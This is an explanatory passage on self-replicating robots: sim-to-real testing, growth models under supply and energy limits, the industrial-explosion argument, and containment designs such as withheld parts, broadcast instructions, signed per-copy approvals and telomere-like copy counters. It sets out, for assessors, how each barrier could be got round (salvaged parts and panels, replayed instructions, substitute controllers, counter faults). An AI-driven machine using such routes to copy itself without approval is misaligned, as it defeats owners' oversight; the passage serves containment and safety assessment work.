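A Northwestern University team used this method for its legged metamachines. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes each module as a ball with a motor and battery inside and a rigid leg on either side. Up to five modules can be bolted together to form any of hundreds of billions of different bodies. A search program proposed bodies, and each learned to walk in simulation.

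When training a single module, the team varied its total mass by up to 30% either way, its leg length from 22 to 28 centimetres and the friction coefficient from 0.6 to 0.8. A remote computer controlled the real modules over Wi-Fi, so the simulator imitated the Wi-Fi delay by choosing at random between the latest command and the one before it. For larger bodies, the team began with narrow ranges and widened them later, because with too much variation at the start a robot could learn to stay still.

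The team built three of the bodies the search had found. On a flat surface, their order from fastest to slowest was the same as in simulation. This is encouraging, but three robots would match the simulated order by chance one time in six. The outdoor tests are better evidence. The robots had trained on a flat simulated plane, yet they walked over grass, mud, sand, gravel and tree roots. Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026), issued when the work appeared in a journal, emphasises that they did so without retraining. The main text of the 2025 preprint lists the surfaces the robots crossed but gives no success rate for each.

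Good transfer in walking doesn't imply good transfer in assembly, and Yu and colleagues say that the metamachines cannot yet add modules to themselves or make copies. Domain randomisation also covers only what the engineers think to vary. If the simulator doesn't model backlash or dirt, varying the friction won't prepare the robot for them.

### Scoring transfer, and doing without a simulator

*The Transferability Approach* (Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, 2013) describes a way to search for robot controllers that accounts for the reality gap, the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and on hardware. The program tried a few controllers on the real robot and measured how far each one's behaviour departed from the simulation. From these results it built a model to predict the difference for untried controllers, then looked for controllers that scored well in simulation and had a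 small predicted difference. In experiments with a wheeled robot and a four-legged one, about ten physical tests were enough to find controllers that worked both in simulation and on hardware. Because the predictions come from so few tests, they may be wrong for a controller unlike any of those tested.

*Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes a "mother robot" at the University of Cambridge that worked without simulation. The mother, which came from the laboratory behind the hot-glue arm described earlier, was a robot arm that built each "child" by gluing together one to five cubes, including ready-made cubes with motors. It then placed the child in a test area, where a camera measured how far it moved. An evolutionary program used the measurements to design the next generation.

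The team ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots, so the arm built 500 in all. The fastest robots of the last generation were on average more than twice as fast as the fastest of the first. No design could benefit from unrealistic friction, because each one had to move on a real surface. Designs that were hard to glue together were also at a disadvantage, which a simulator would reflect only if it modeled the gluing.

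Physical testing is slower than simulation. If building and testing each robot takes ten minutes, 500 robots take about 83 hours, while a simulator can test thousands of designs at once. The results also apply only to the surface and cubes the team used. Despite its name, the mother robot did not reproduce, because none of its children could build anything.

### How well simulated scores predict real ones

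Many recent robots run on a learned policy, a program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Several teams have run the same policies in simulation and on hardware and compared the success rates. They usually report the Pearson correlation, *r*, which equals 1 when the paired rates lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

Most published values of *r* are high. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built simulated copies of six real scenes from video and obtained an average *r* of 0.9, with 0.81 in the worst scene. Ranawaka and colleagues obtained an average of 0.911 over seven tasks. *WorldComposer* (2026), which compared three tasks, reported 0.91, and *X2Real* reported 0.84. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reported a lowest value of 0.897 for tasks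 involving soft objects.

Some teams replace the physics calculations with an AI model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation (*r*) of 0.989 over eight policies using this method, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 over six. The second test was easier because the model received each policy's actions and only had to predict the outcome. In a full simulation, a wrong image can lead the policy to a wrong action, which makes the next image worse.

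A high correlation does not mean that the scores are equal. If every simulated score were exactly a third of the real one, *r* would still be 1. These examples come from Ranawaka and colleagues, whose average *r* was above 0.9:

| Task | Policy | Success on hardware | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishes | π<sub>0</sub> | 100% | 34% |
| Storing a marker in a drawer | π<sub>0</sub> | 48% | 4% |
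| Putting a marker in a cup | π<sub>0.5</sub> | 92% | 88% |
| Clearing a table | GR00T N1.7 | 8% | 28% |

Across the study's 29 pairs of scores, the simulated and real success rates differ by an average of 17 percentage points. The average difference is 36 points on the three tasks the team considered more challenging, and 9 on the other four. Errors that multiply over several steps would produce this pattern, although the team also trained the policies differently for the harder tasks. The simulated and real rates agreed more closely when the team started the simulated robot partway through a task, for instance with the drawer already open.

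The number of policies matters too. Ranawaka and colleagues tested only three on each of the harder tasks and found values of *r* between 0.88 and 0.92. With three policies, *r* must exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, whereas 0.71 is enough with eight, as in *RoboWorld*.

How well simulated results predict performance on hardware depends heavily on the simulator. Jain and colleagues also tried their policies on Libero, a widely used simulated benchmark. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, but on real robots they ranged from poor to good, so a high Libero score was almost no help in choosing a policy.

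These studies support using a well-matched simulator to decide which of several policies is probably best. They give much weaker support to claims such as "this robot will succeed 90% of the time". The tasks mostly involve picking up, moving and placing household objects, and no study tests a robot that assembles another robot. Jain and colleagues warn that complex contact and soft materials are still difficult to simulate, and that their method doesn't entirely replace hardware tests.

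### When no failure has occurred

A robot that succeeds twenty times in a row may still have a success rate of only 86%, and the same reasoning gives a limit for any number of trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

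The approximation is good once *n* is above about 30. After 100 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a robot with 100 joints would have no faulty joints only about one time in twenty.

To have a 90% chance of completing 100 joints, a robot needs a failure rate of about 0.1% per joint. Demonstrating this takes about 3,000 joints in a row without a failure. The MIT robots' solder joints take six minutes each, so the test would last 300 hours. If one of *n* joints failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 4.7/*n*, and the test would need about 4,700 joints to support the same claim. Alternatively, the developer could build 29 complete robots without a failure, which supports a 90% success rate for the whole job without assuming that joints fail independently.

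The formula requires that the trials run under the same conditions and that their number be fixed in advance. If the team changes the gripper halfway through, it should restart the count. If some trials fail, an assessor can use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which extend the same reasoning to any number of failures. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) uses them for policies tested from 20 starting positions per task.

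Simulated trials do not count towards *n*. A million simulated joints without a failure put a very tight limit on the failure rate in the simulator, but the limit for the hardware still depends on how many joints the real robot has made.

### Tests that hide an ability

In a safety assessment, the more dangerous mistake is to underestimate what a robot can do, whereas someone judging its usefulness mainly has to avoid overestimating it. Testing only in simulation can lead to underestimation. In the dish-stacking result, for example, a policy that succeeded every time on hardware succeeded only 34% of the time in simulation.

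A careless set-up can make a simulation understate a robot's ability even more. Jain and colleagues briefly train each policy on simulated examples before testing it, so that it gets used to the simulator's images. Ranawaka and colleagues left out this step when they used PolaRiS for comparison, and π<sub>0.5</sub> then put the marker in the cup in only 4% of simulated runs, compared with 92% of runs on the real robot. If the task had been to open a safety gate, the simulated result could have led assessors to seriously underestimate the danger.

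Testing modules separately can also mislead. A single metamachine module could not roll across grass, but bodies made of several modules walked over it. An assessor who tested only single modules might have accepted a strip of lawn as a barrier. For robots that can join together, the test has to include the largest and most capable bodies the available modules can form.

New software can also give an existing body new abilities. After Yu and colleagues removed parts of a five-module robot, the damaged robot moved better under a program they had trained on several kinds of damage than under its original control program. A finding that a damaged robot cannot move therefore applies only to the program tested, and the assessor should repeat the test when the program changes.

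A test for a dangerous ability should give the robot every reasonable advantage, such as the best available control program, a skilled operator, charged batteries, favourable ground and repeated attempts. If the robot still fails every time, the formula for zero failures can be used for zero successes instead. Suppose a robot tries 100 times to undo the latch of its enclosure and never succeeds. Its true success rate could still be 3% per attempt, which would give it a 95% chance of opening the latch at least once in the next 100.

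## Estimating how fast the number of machines could grow

Once hardware tests have shown that a robot can copy itself, an assessor can estimate how quickly its numbers would rise. The estimate starts from the doubling time, *T*. If *N*<sub>0</sub> robots double every *T* days and nothing slows them down, the number after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = *N*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>.

If a robot needed 30 days to build one working copy, and parent and copy both immediately started building more, one robot would become 2 after 30 days, 4 after 60 and 4,096 after 360. No existing machine comes close to this, but the example helps show how each limit affects growth.

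The doubling time can differ from the time it takes to build a copy. If only half of the attempts succeed, the number of robots grows by half every 30 days, so it doubles every 51 days and one robot becomes only about 130 after 360 days. The number can also more than double every 30 days. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) considers machines that put each component of a copy to work as soon as it is finished. The 2 in the formula then becomes *e*, about 2.718, and one robot becomes about 163,000 after 360 days. A partly built robot is seldom much use, however, and Freitas expects most designs to wait for the complete copy.

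### Four limits

*Imported parts.* Suppose that each copy needs a set of motors, batteries and chips that the robot cannot make, and that suppliers deliver 100 sets a month (30 days). For seven months the robots need fewer sets than that, and their number reaches 128. From then on they can add only 100 a month, so there are 628 on day 360. If *I* is the number of sets delivered each month, the rule is

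*N*<sub>next month</sub> = *N* + min(*N*, *I*).

This assumes that nobody keeps the unused sets from the early months. If the robots can stockpile them, the total on day 360 is 1,201, so an assessor needs to check the storeroom as well as the delivery rate.

*Salvage.* If there are no deliveries but the surroundings contain 1,000 usable sets of parts, the robots number 512 on day 270, use up the last 489 sets over the next month and stop at 1,001. A stock of 2,000 sets would prolong the growth by only one month. The scarcest component limits the number of sets, so 8,000 motors and 300 batteries make 300 sets if each robot needs one battery.

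Real scrap would run out more gradually, because the last usable parts are the hardest to find. Freitas and Merkle give the logistic equation, which biologists often use for this kind of slowdown:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *r* is the unrestricted growth rate and *K* is the largest number the surroundings can support. With *K* at 1,001 and the same initial doubling time, there are about 506 robots on day 300 and 805 on day 360.

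*Energy.* Suppose the site has 600 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, roughly what 750 square metres of solar panels would supply in a sunny place. Each robot uses 1 kilowatt-hour a day to keep running, and building a copy takes another 60. By day 240 there are 256 robots, too many for all of them to build at full speed, and each new robot leaves less electricity for building. The number reaches 578 on day 360 and can't pass 600, because 600 robots use the whole supply just to keep running.

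If one robot in five breaks down each month after finishing its copy, the number of robots grows by 80% a month instead of doubling and reaches 1,157 on day 360.

| Day | No limit | 100 imported sets a month | 1,000 salvageable sets | 600 kWh a day | One in five fails each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 34 |
| 240 | 256 | 228 | 256 | 256 | 110 |
| 300 | 1,024 | 428 | 1,001 | 514 | 357 |
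| 360 | 4,096 | 628 | 1,001 | 578 | 1,157 |

The first four columns are identical on day 180. Six months of steady doubling is therefore no evidence against a supply limit, and the assessor has to examine the supplies to find the limits.

Several limits can also apply at once. If 100 imported sets arrive and one robot in five fails each month, the number of robots levels off at 500, where failures equal deliveries. With a fixed stock of salvage, the number would peak and then fall, unless the robots could recover parts from broken ones.

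Machines that stay in one place also run out of room for copies. Freitas and Merkle cite a calculation for hexagonal units that place their copies against their own sides. After five generations the inner units have no free side left, so exponential growth ends. Only units at the edge can still make copies, and the total then grows roughly with the square of time. Mobile robots can move to open space, but the travel adds to the time each copy takes.

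### More than one working copy before failure

Let *b* be the average number of working copies a robot makes each month, and *m* the share of robots that fail each month. Freitas and Merkle write the growth rate as *R* = *b* − *m*, so the population grows only if *b* is larger than *m*. Because the average robot lasts 1/*m* months, this is the same as requiring that

*c* = *b*/*m* > 1,

where *c* is the average number of working copies that a robot makes before it fails. A copy counts as working only if it can make copies too.

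The number of machines can therefore grow only if they are reliable enough. A robot with 100 joints and a 99% success rate per joint completes only 37% of the copies it attempts. If it attempts one copy a month, it must last more than 81 days on average, or its line will die out. At 99.9% per joint, 33 days is enough.

A line with *c* below 1 can still produce many machines before it ends. Each starting robot leads on average to 1/(1 − *c*) robots, including itself, so if *c* is 0.9, releasing 1,000 robots leads on average to a total of 10,000, including the original 1,000. A line with *c* above 1 can still die out by chance. If copying and failure occur randomly at steady rates, a line that starts with one robot dies out with probability 1/*c*. For *c* = 2 that is one chance in two, but with ten starting robots it is about one in a thousand. A test in which a single robot failed to establish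 itself is therefore weak evidence that a group would fail too.

A cap on the number of copies each machine can make has a similar effect. Freitas and Merkle describe work from 1980 on machines that make a fixed number of copies and then switch to useful production. In the example, there are 13 robots on day 360 if each stops after one copy, and 609 if each stops after two.

None of the demonstrations described earlier provides both *b* and *m*.

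### If people make the parts

Lipson argues that runaway replication is not an issue while people make the parts. His argument relies on the import limit. For example, 100 copies of the Columbia "seal" would need 500 new modules, which somebody would have to decide to build. In the same Science News Explores article, Amira Abdel-Rahman of MIT adds that her robots carry out individual programmed steps and have no artificial intelligence. Her point is less reassuring, because bacteria multiply without intelligence.

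Lipson's argument holds only if parts arrive at a limited rate and their makers can stop supplying them. Salvage removes the second condition, because the people who made the motors in a scrapyard can no longer withhold them. With a million salvageable sets of parts, the number of robots could keep doubling every 30 days for 20 months. The robots would have to find, test and remove parts by themselves, which nobody has demonstrated.

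Profit could remove the first condition without any new technical ability. If each robot earned enough in a month to pay for another set of parts, its owner would have a reason to order one, and suppliers would have a reason to expand. People would still make every part, but the supply would grow with the number of robots. Any supplier could refuse to sell, but it would lose a good customer.

The argument would fail most directly if robots could make their own parts. Science News Explores mentions that robots may one day do this with materials that other robots have collected. Robots might also take over the work in existing parts factories, which is the industrial version of self-replication discussed below.

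### Why grey goo is a poor model for large robots

The best-known warning about runaway replication, the "grey goo" scenario, concerned machines smaller than a living cell. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, which would build things from individual atoms or small groups of them. In a calculation that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, he assumed a replicator of a billion atoms that handles a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion replicators. In less than a day, they would weigh a ton. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous "bacteria" of this kind could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

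Drexler's calculation uses the doubling formula with no limits, and Freitas later worked out what the limits might be. He assumed a simpler replicator of about 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. Without limits, one such machine could convert the biosphere in about two hours. He then considered several limits:

- Replicators that drift on the wind need about 30 days to spread around the world from one release site, but only 6 hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites.
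- Some of the elements they need are scarce. A shortage of sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower.
- Building each kilogram of replicator releases about 100 megajoules of waste heat. If the replicators work slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C, the conversion takes about 20 months.

Freitas concluded that faster replicators would run hotter, so vigilant monitoring would detect them sooner. The 20-month estimate depends heavily on the heat figure. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, and in Freitas's table the last doubling would then take about 14 hours for the same warming. He knew of no design that could achieve this.

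Freitas and Merkle also quote a list of five abilities that a tiny grey goo machine would have to combine: moving, keeping out chemicals and ultraviolet light, storing and reading its own plans, breaking down whatever it finds into simple ingredients, and building with them. Drexler later played down the scenario. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports his view that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, and he calls grey goo "an obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*.

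Neither analysis applies directly to robots of everyday size. The machines in Drexler's analysis are fast because they are small. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can move back and forth about fifty million times as fast. A 20-kilogram robot has no such advantage. The small printer in the worked account of closure would take nearly 16 days to make the plastic parts for one copy.

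Large robots also differ from Freitas's replicators in the raw materials they can use. His replicators can use living matter as both building material and fuel, and he says almost no other natural material can serve as both. A forest would provide a large robot with wood, but no motors or processors. Rock contains metals but very little usable energy, so a robot that mined it would need sunlight or another energy source.

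The reassuring part of Freitas's analysis does not apply to these robots either. The 4,096 robots in the example would weigh 82 tonnes if each weighed 20 kilograms. Even if building them released 100 megajoules per kilogram, the heat would average only about 260 kilowatts over 360 days, far too little to affect the Earth's temperature. Inspectors would therefore have to look for the robots or the parts they had taken.

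### The industrial explosion

Because a single robot cannot contain a chip plant, the "industrial explosion" argument is about a whole industrial economy that copies itself. In this economy, AI and robots have replaced human workers across a network of mines, power stations and factories.

Binder (2026) makes the most detailed estimate, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also operate robots. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. In his model, robots and chips replace workers and become goods that the economy has to produce. Von Neumann, whose tape scheme appeared earlier, also found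 a way to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

Binder finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in "well under two years" once he allows for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months. A simplified economy with a single product shows why these figures are so short. If each unit of capital produces *y* units a year after materials and wear, and the owners reinvest a share *s* of that, the doubling time in years is

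*T* = ln 2 / (*sy*).

If *y* is 0.83, the number of machines doubles in 10 months with full reinvestment and in 20 months with half. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and extra factories are of little use without workers.

These rates apply to an economy that has already automated. In Binder's model, electricity generation during the transition doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

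Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the possibility of far faster growth, with output doubling every week. In the three phases they describe, AI first directs human workers, then autonomous replicators take over, and finally factories build with atomic precision. Fifty-two weekly doublings would multiply output by about 4.5 quadrillion, so limits on natural resources would end such growth well within a year.

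Binder calculates what would follow if AI could do all of this work. The calculation provides no evidence about when AI might be able to do it, and he says current systems are not close to AGI.

### Robots in robot factories

Robots already help to make robots in a limited way. The Chinese company UBTech has opened a 14,000-square-metre plant for humanoid robots. According to Fronda.pl's *Fabryka przyszłości już działa*, humanoids and autonomous vehicles deliver components and move materials there, while collaborative robots, remote manipulators and rotating stands help with final assembly. Vesti.bg's *Ерата на машините* adds that the humanoids work alongside people, unpacking, stacking, loading and carrying.

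The earlier test was whose absence would end the process. Production would probably stop without the people, whereas people or ordinary vehicles could carry the boxes if the humanoids left. The plant also depends on parts from other companies. Fronda.pl quotes UBTech vice-president Fang Jianxin as saying that mass production cannot exist without China's supply chain. Lin (2026), in *Humanoid robots near mass production as suppliers face precision, ramp-up test*, identifies precision and the speed of expansion as the challenges for those suppliers.

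It takes some arithmetic to compare claims about output. TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory that can build an android* reports one robot every ten minutes and 10,000 a year. Running day and night at that speed, the line would make more than 52,000 a year, so 10,000 takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly one shift a day. Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* describes another line, run by Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision, that completes a robot every 30 minutes and also makes about 10,000 a year. At a third of the speed, it would have to run for about 5,000 hours.

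Actual output has been lower than such capacities might suggest. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα: Μέσα στα εργοστάσια* cites an estimate by the research institute MERICS that China made about 12,800 humanoids in 2025, and notes that other estimates differ because companies define humanoids differently. Vesti.bg reports that UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026. This is hard to believe, since the company put its annual capacity for full-size humanoids at just over 6,000 in late 2025. Even if all of its $178.8 million revenue for the half-year came from humanoids, that would be only about $11,000 per robot, while Fox News reports that UBTech was still trying to get its costs below $20,000. The count may include smaller or simpler machines.

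Production of conventional industrial robots is a better guide to the pace. Fronda.pl cites Chinese government statistics showing that factories made 98,677 of them in July 2026, 30.2% more than a year earlier. If that rate continued, annual output would double about every 2.6 years. This is fast, but it reflects human investment, labour and demand, so it does not measure how quickly robots can reproduce.

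Robots' limited abilities are another constraint on growth. HuffPost Greece reports that humanoids are still well behind people in speed and reliability, and that conventional robot arms remain cheaper and more efficient. In *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), industry executives say that the machines struggle with tasks that require intuition or departing from programmed routines. Fox News also names software as the main obstacle. Binder would agree that the robots need better AI, since he thinks the hardware is already good enough.

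An assessor can judge whether robot factories are approaching self-replication by tracking the hours of human work that go into each robot, including work at suppliers. If a factory doubles its output by hiring twice as many people, the hours per robot stay the same. If the hours fall towards zero across the whole supply chain, the number of available workers will no longer limit growth.

### Chips, minerals, power and permits

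Binder considers several objections to rapid growth and argues that none would stop it. Robots and chips make up only a small fraction of the output in his model, so he finds that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change the growth rate. This addresses the concern that chips will be expensive, but not that they will be unavailable, because an input can be a tiny share of the total and still be essential, as the dopants are in the planned space factory.

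Construction time makes the chip problem harder. If a plant takes *L* years to build and the economy doubles every *T* years, the capacity under construction must always be 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup> − 1 times the capacity already running. If a chip plant takes three years to build, an economy that doubles every year would need seven times its existing chip capacity under construction, and one that doubles every two years would need 1.8 times.

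Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output and that the ground contains enough minerals for a much larger economy. Only oil would run short. But a new mine can take many years to open, so a shortage could slow growth for years even when ore is plentiful. At today's costs, he expects an economy that gave up fossil fuels to double about every two years instead of every year. Power is the slowest part of his transition, so the four years for the first doubling of electricity are a better guide to the early stage than the headline rate.

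Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because workers from the other 19 could move into it. This works if most people can learn the remaining task quickly, but less well if it takes years of training, as repairing the machines in a chip plant does.

Binder accepts that regulation would slow the process but doubts it would stop it, because the profits would be enormous and the factories could move to wherever governments allowed them. This is a political judgement that he does not test with the input-output tables. A permissive country would still need chips and the equipment to make them. If only a few firms could supply that equipment, their home governments could slow the expansion elsewhere by restricting exports.

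## Designing containment

A shortage of parts or power can stop robots from multiplying, but only until they get better at finding what they lack. Containment adds deliberate limits so that a machine cannot copy itself without its owner's approval. For each barrier, an assessor needs to know how it works, what it costs, how it could fail and how anyone would notice.

Freitas and Merkle set three criteria for an acceptable molecular machine, and the criteria also suit larger machines. The design should be safe, which includes not competing with people or other living things for resources. It should be unable to evolve, and it should produce almost no waste, mainly because handling waste takes extra operations and time. The molecular machines they describe would not compete with living things for carbon, because they would use simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene. Competition would be harder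 to avoid for a robot that builds from salvage, because people also want working motors and batteries.

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, is developing parts of a self-replicating machine for the Moon. With the computer scientist A. E. Eiben, he drew up a list of controls for it, modelled on the layered air defences of the Royal Navy. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, propose six:

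1. Build all the machines in a central factory, so that none can copy itself.
2. Supply sodium and chlorine only from Earth, so that people there can cut them off.
3. Supply tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium only from a central source at the Moon's south pole, as a second cut-off.
4. Fix the settings of each machine's artificial neural network, so that it cannot learn while it works.
5. Let the machines receive signals but not transmit to one another, so that they cannot pool their computing power.
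6. Protect the building description with codes that detect and correct errors, so that the machines cannot evolve.

Ellery and Eiben rely mainly on the two cut-offs and the error correction. They reject the central factory as impractical because it would remove most of the benefit of self-replication.

### Withholding a critical part

Each of the two lunar cut-offs would stop many processes at once. Without salt from Earth, the machine could not make clear glass, silicone oils or one type of motor magnet, and it could not renew the electrolyte it uses to extract metals. Without the metals from the south pole, it could not make tool steel, another type of magnet or the vacuum tubes it would use for computing. A builder might find a substitute for one missing part, but could hardly find substitutes for everything these processes need. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that the salt cut-off would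 not be possible on Mars, and that central supply points become bottlenecks as the machines multiply.

A cut-off also works slowly if the machines have a stockpile. In the earlier example where 100 sets of parts arrive each month, there are 128 robots on day 210 and, if they keep unused parts, 573 spare sets. If the supplier stops deliveries that day, the robots can still use the spare sets to increase their number to 701. The owner can prevent this by ordering parts only for approved copies, but then a late delivery also delays legitimate work.

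On Earth, the bigger problem is salvage. Withholding processors, batteries, sensors and motors would only slow down a robot that could use scrap, because discarded laptops, power tools and washing machines are full of these parts.

The owner should therefore withhold something that scrap does not contain and that is hard to replace, such as a special connector made by a single firm. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) similarly suggest in *Robot Evolution* that people control the supply of an ingredient every robot needs. Each worn-out robot becomes scrap that contains a connector, so the owner also has to collect every dead machine. Containment has failed if the fleet grows by more than the number of connectors delivered, or if a working robot has a connector from a machine listed as scrapped.

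### Withholding energy

An owner can build robots that cannot generate power and let them charge only at docks that unlock for registered machines. The dock's meter would then show unapproved copying, since printing the plastic parts for one copy of the hypothetical 20-kilogram robot would take 38 kilowatt-hours.

This barrier shortens the robot's working range, and the robot may run flat at a bad moment, such as while it is supporting a load. The barrier fails if the robot finds a wall socket or a solar panel. In a place with the equivalent of five hours of full sun a day, one salvaged 300-watt panel would supply the 38 kilowatt-hours in about 25 days. If someone finds a robot still moving after it has stayed away from the docks for longer than its battery lasts, that is a warning sign that it has another source of power.

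### Broadcasting instructions instead of storing them

Unlike von Neumann's machine, which carries its own description, machines in a broadcast architecture store no building plan. They act only on instructions sent from outside, so a machine that leaves the transmitter's range can't build anything. Freitas and Merkle make this their main safeguard and expect it to virtually eliminate the chance of replication outside a controlled, artificial setting. In one passage, they prefer the term "exponential assembly" to "self-replication", partly to avoid confusion with living things, which carry their instructions in their DNA.

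Broadcasting instructions suits molecular arms because millions of identical arms in identical surroundings can all follow the same signal. Robots in a scrapyard each face different objects, so either the transmitter must receive data from every robot and send each one its own instructions, or the robots must make more decisions themselves. A robot that can work out how to remove a motor from an unfamiliar printer already has some of the knowledge that the broadcast was meant to withhold. Broadcasting is therefore a better barrier for robots that join standard modules than for robots that salvage parts. The Columbia budding robots come close to using broadcasting, since they depend on commands from the operator's computer.

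Distance makes the robots slower to supervise. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and the round trip to Mars can take around 45 minutes.

A machine could defeat the barrier by recording the instructions and replaying them later. The designer can give it too little memory to hold the whole plan, although a plan with many repeated parts could still be compressed to fit. An intruder could also transmit their own instructions, so the machines should accept only commands with a valid digital signature. The owner can check for a stored plan by switching off the transmitter without warning and seeing whether any machine keeps building after it has finished its last instruction.

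Ellery and Eiben's rule against transmitting has a different purpose, and the owner should apply it only to messages between machines, because machines that could not transmit at all could not report faults or their position.

### Permission for each copy

The owner can also require a separate approval for every new machine. For example, the owner's server could issue a digitally signed, single-use code, without which the new machine's controller would not start. The machines would hold only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so a thief who took a robot apart could not issue approvals.

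Issuing approvals takes staff as well as a radio link. In the earlier example of unlimited growth, the robots would need 2,048 approvals in the twelfth month, which is 341 hours of work at ten minutes each. Overworked staff may start to approve requests without reading them, which makes the barrier ineffective. The barrier also fails if somebody steals the private key, or if a robot fits its copy with a salvaged controller that doesn't require a code. A physical count would reveal either of these last two failures, because it would find more machines than approvals, but it would not reveal careless approval.

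Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, describes a limit on copying that works without a radio link. He based it on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, which get shorter each time a cell divides until the cell stops dividing. The memory that stores the machine's description would end in a tail of blank memory cells. Before each round of copying, the machine would physically remove one blank cell, then pass the shortened tail to its offspring. Copying would stop when no blank cells were left.

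If every machine makes *r* copies in each round, the number of machines after *i* rounds is

*P* = (1 + *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>.

With two copies per round, a tail of 13 cells allows about 1.6 million machines. One cell too many would allow 4.8 million, so the owner must get the length exactly right.

Making two copies with identical tails requires a second counter. Ellery warns that if this counter malfunctions, the machine could keep copying itself without limit, as a cancer cell does. His last line of defence is a stored computer virus that activates when a machine starts a third copy in the same round. The virus could set every connection in the neural network to zero, but thin metal whiskers sometimes grow across gaps in circuits and might reconnect the network. So Ellery also describes a virus that would rewrite the network's settings so that it only outputs those settings, which would leave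 the machine unable to reproduce.

Even a rare fault matters in a large population. If the counter fails once in a million copies, the chance of at least one failure while the population grows to 1.6 million is about 80%. One faulty machine could then start a line with no limit. Inspectors could detect this by comparing the length of a machine's tail with its generation number, if they record that number separately.

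### Fixing the controller so that it cannot learn

Ellery and Eiben would train each neural network in advance and then build its settings into the hardware. They have demonstrated this with a circuit of two artificial neurons that steered a small desktop robot around obstacles. This helps assessors because the robot will operate with the same controller they tested.

Fixing a robot's controller to prevent learning is difficult because no two manufactured circuits are exactly alike. Each network needs some adjustment after it is built, and the machinery for making that adjustment could also be used for learning. Salvage makes the conflict worse, because a robot that fits an unfamiliar motor has to recalibrate, which a completely fixed controller prevents. An owner who wants a robot that can use salvaged parts but cannot learn has to allow a few adjustable settings, such as motor speed, and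 lock the rest.

An AI model whose settings never change can still act differently if it reads new instructions or keeps notes from earlier tasks, so the owner has to restrict its memory too. The owner can detect changes by comparing the stored settings with the approved version and giving the robot the same test tasks at intervals.

Ellery and Eiben also consider letting the machines learn or evolve within limits, but doubt that this would be safe. They argue that partial control is more dangerous than none because it gives an illusion of control. Taken literally, this argument would also count against the six controls they list, since each is partial. It is more convincing as a warning against relaxing other precautions when one control seems to work.

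### Checking the description for copying errors

Since offspring inherit copying errors, a population that copies its own plans can evolve unless something removes the errors. If a description has *n* bits and each bit has a chance ε of being copied wrongly, a copy contains *n*ε errors on average. The chance that it contains none is

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*n*ε</sup>.

For a description of 10 million bits, the results at three error rates are:

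| Error rate per bit | Average errors per copy | Copies with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>) | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in a billion (10<sup>−9</sup>) | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10<sup>−15</sup> | 0.00000001 | 1 in 100 million |

According to Ellery and Eiben, the first rate is typical of spacecraft communications, space systems routinely achieve the second, and the third is desirable for a population of up to a million machines. At the second rate, about 12% of descriptions would contain an error after 13 copies in a row.

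A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole description. The machine recalculates it for each new copy and rejects any copy whose checksum differs from the original's. If errors change the checksum at random, a corrupted copy passes a *k*-bit checksum with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 bits and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits.

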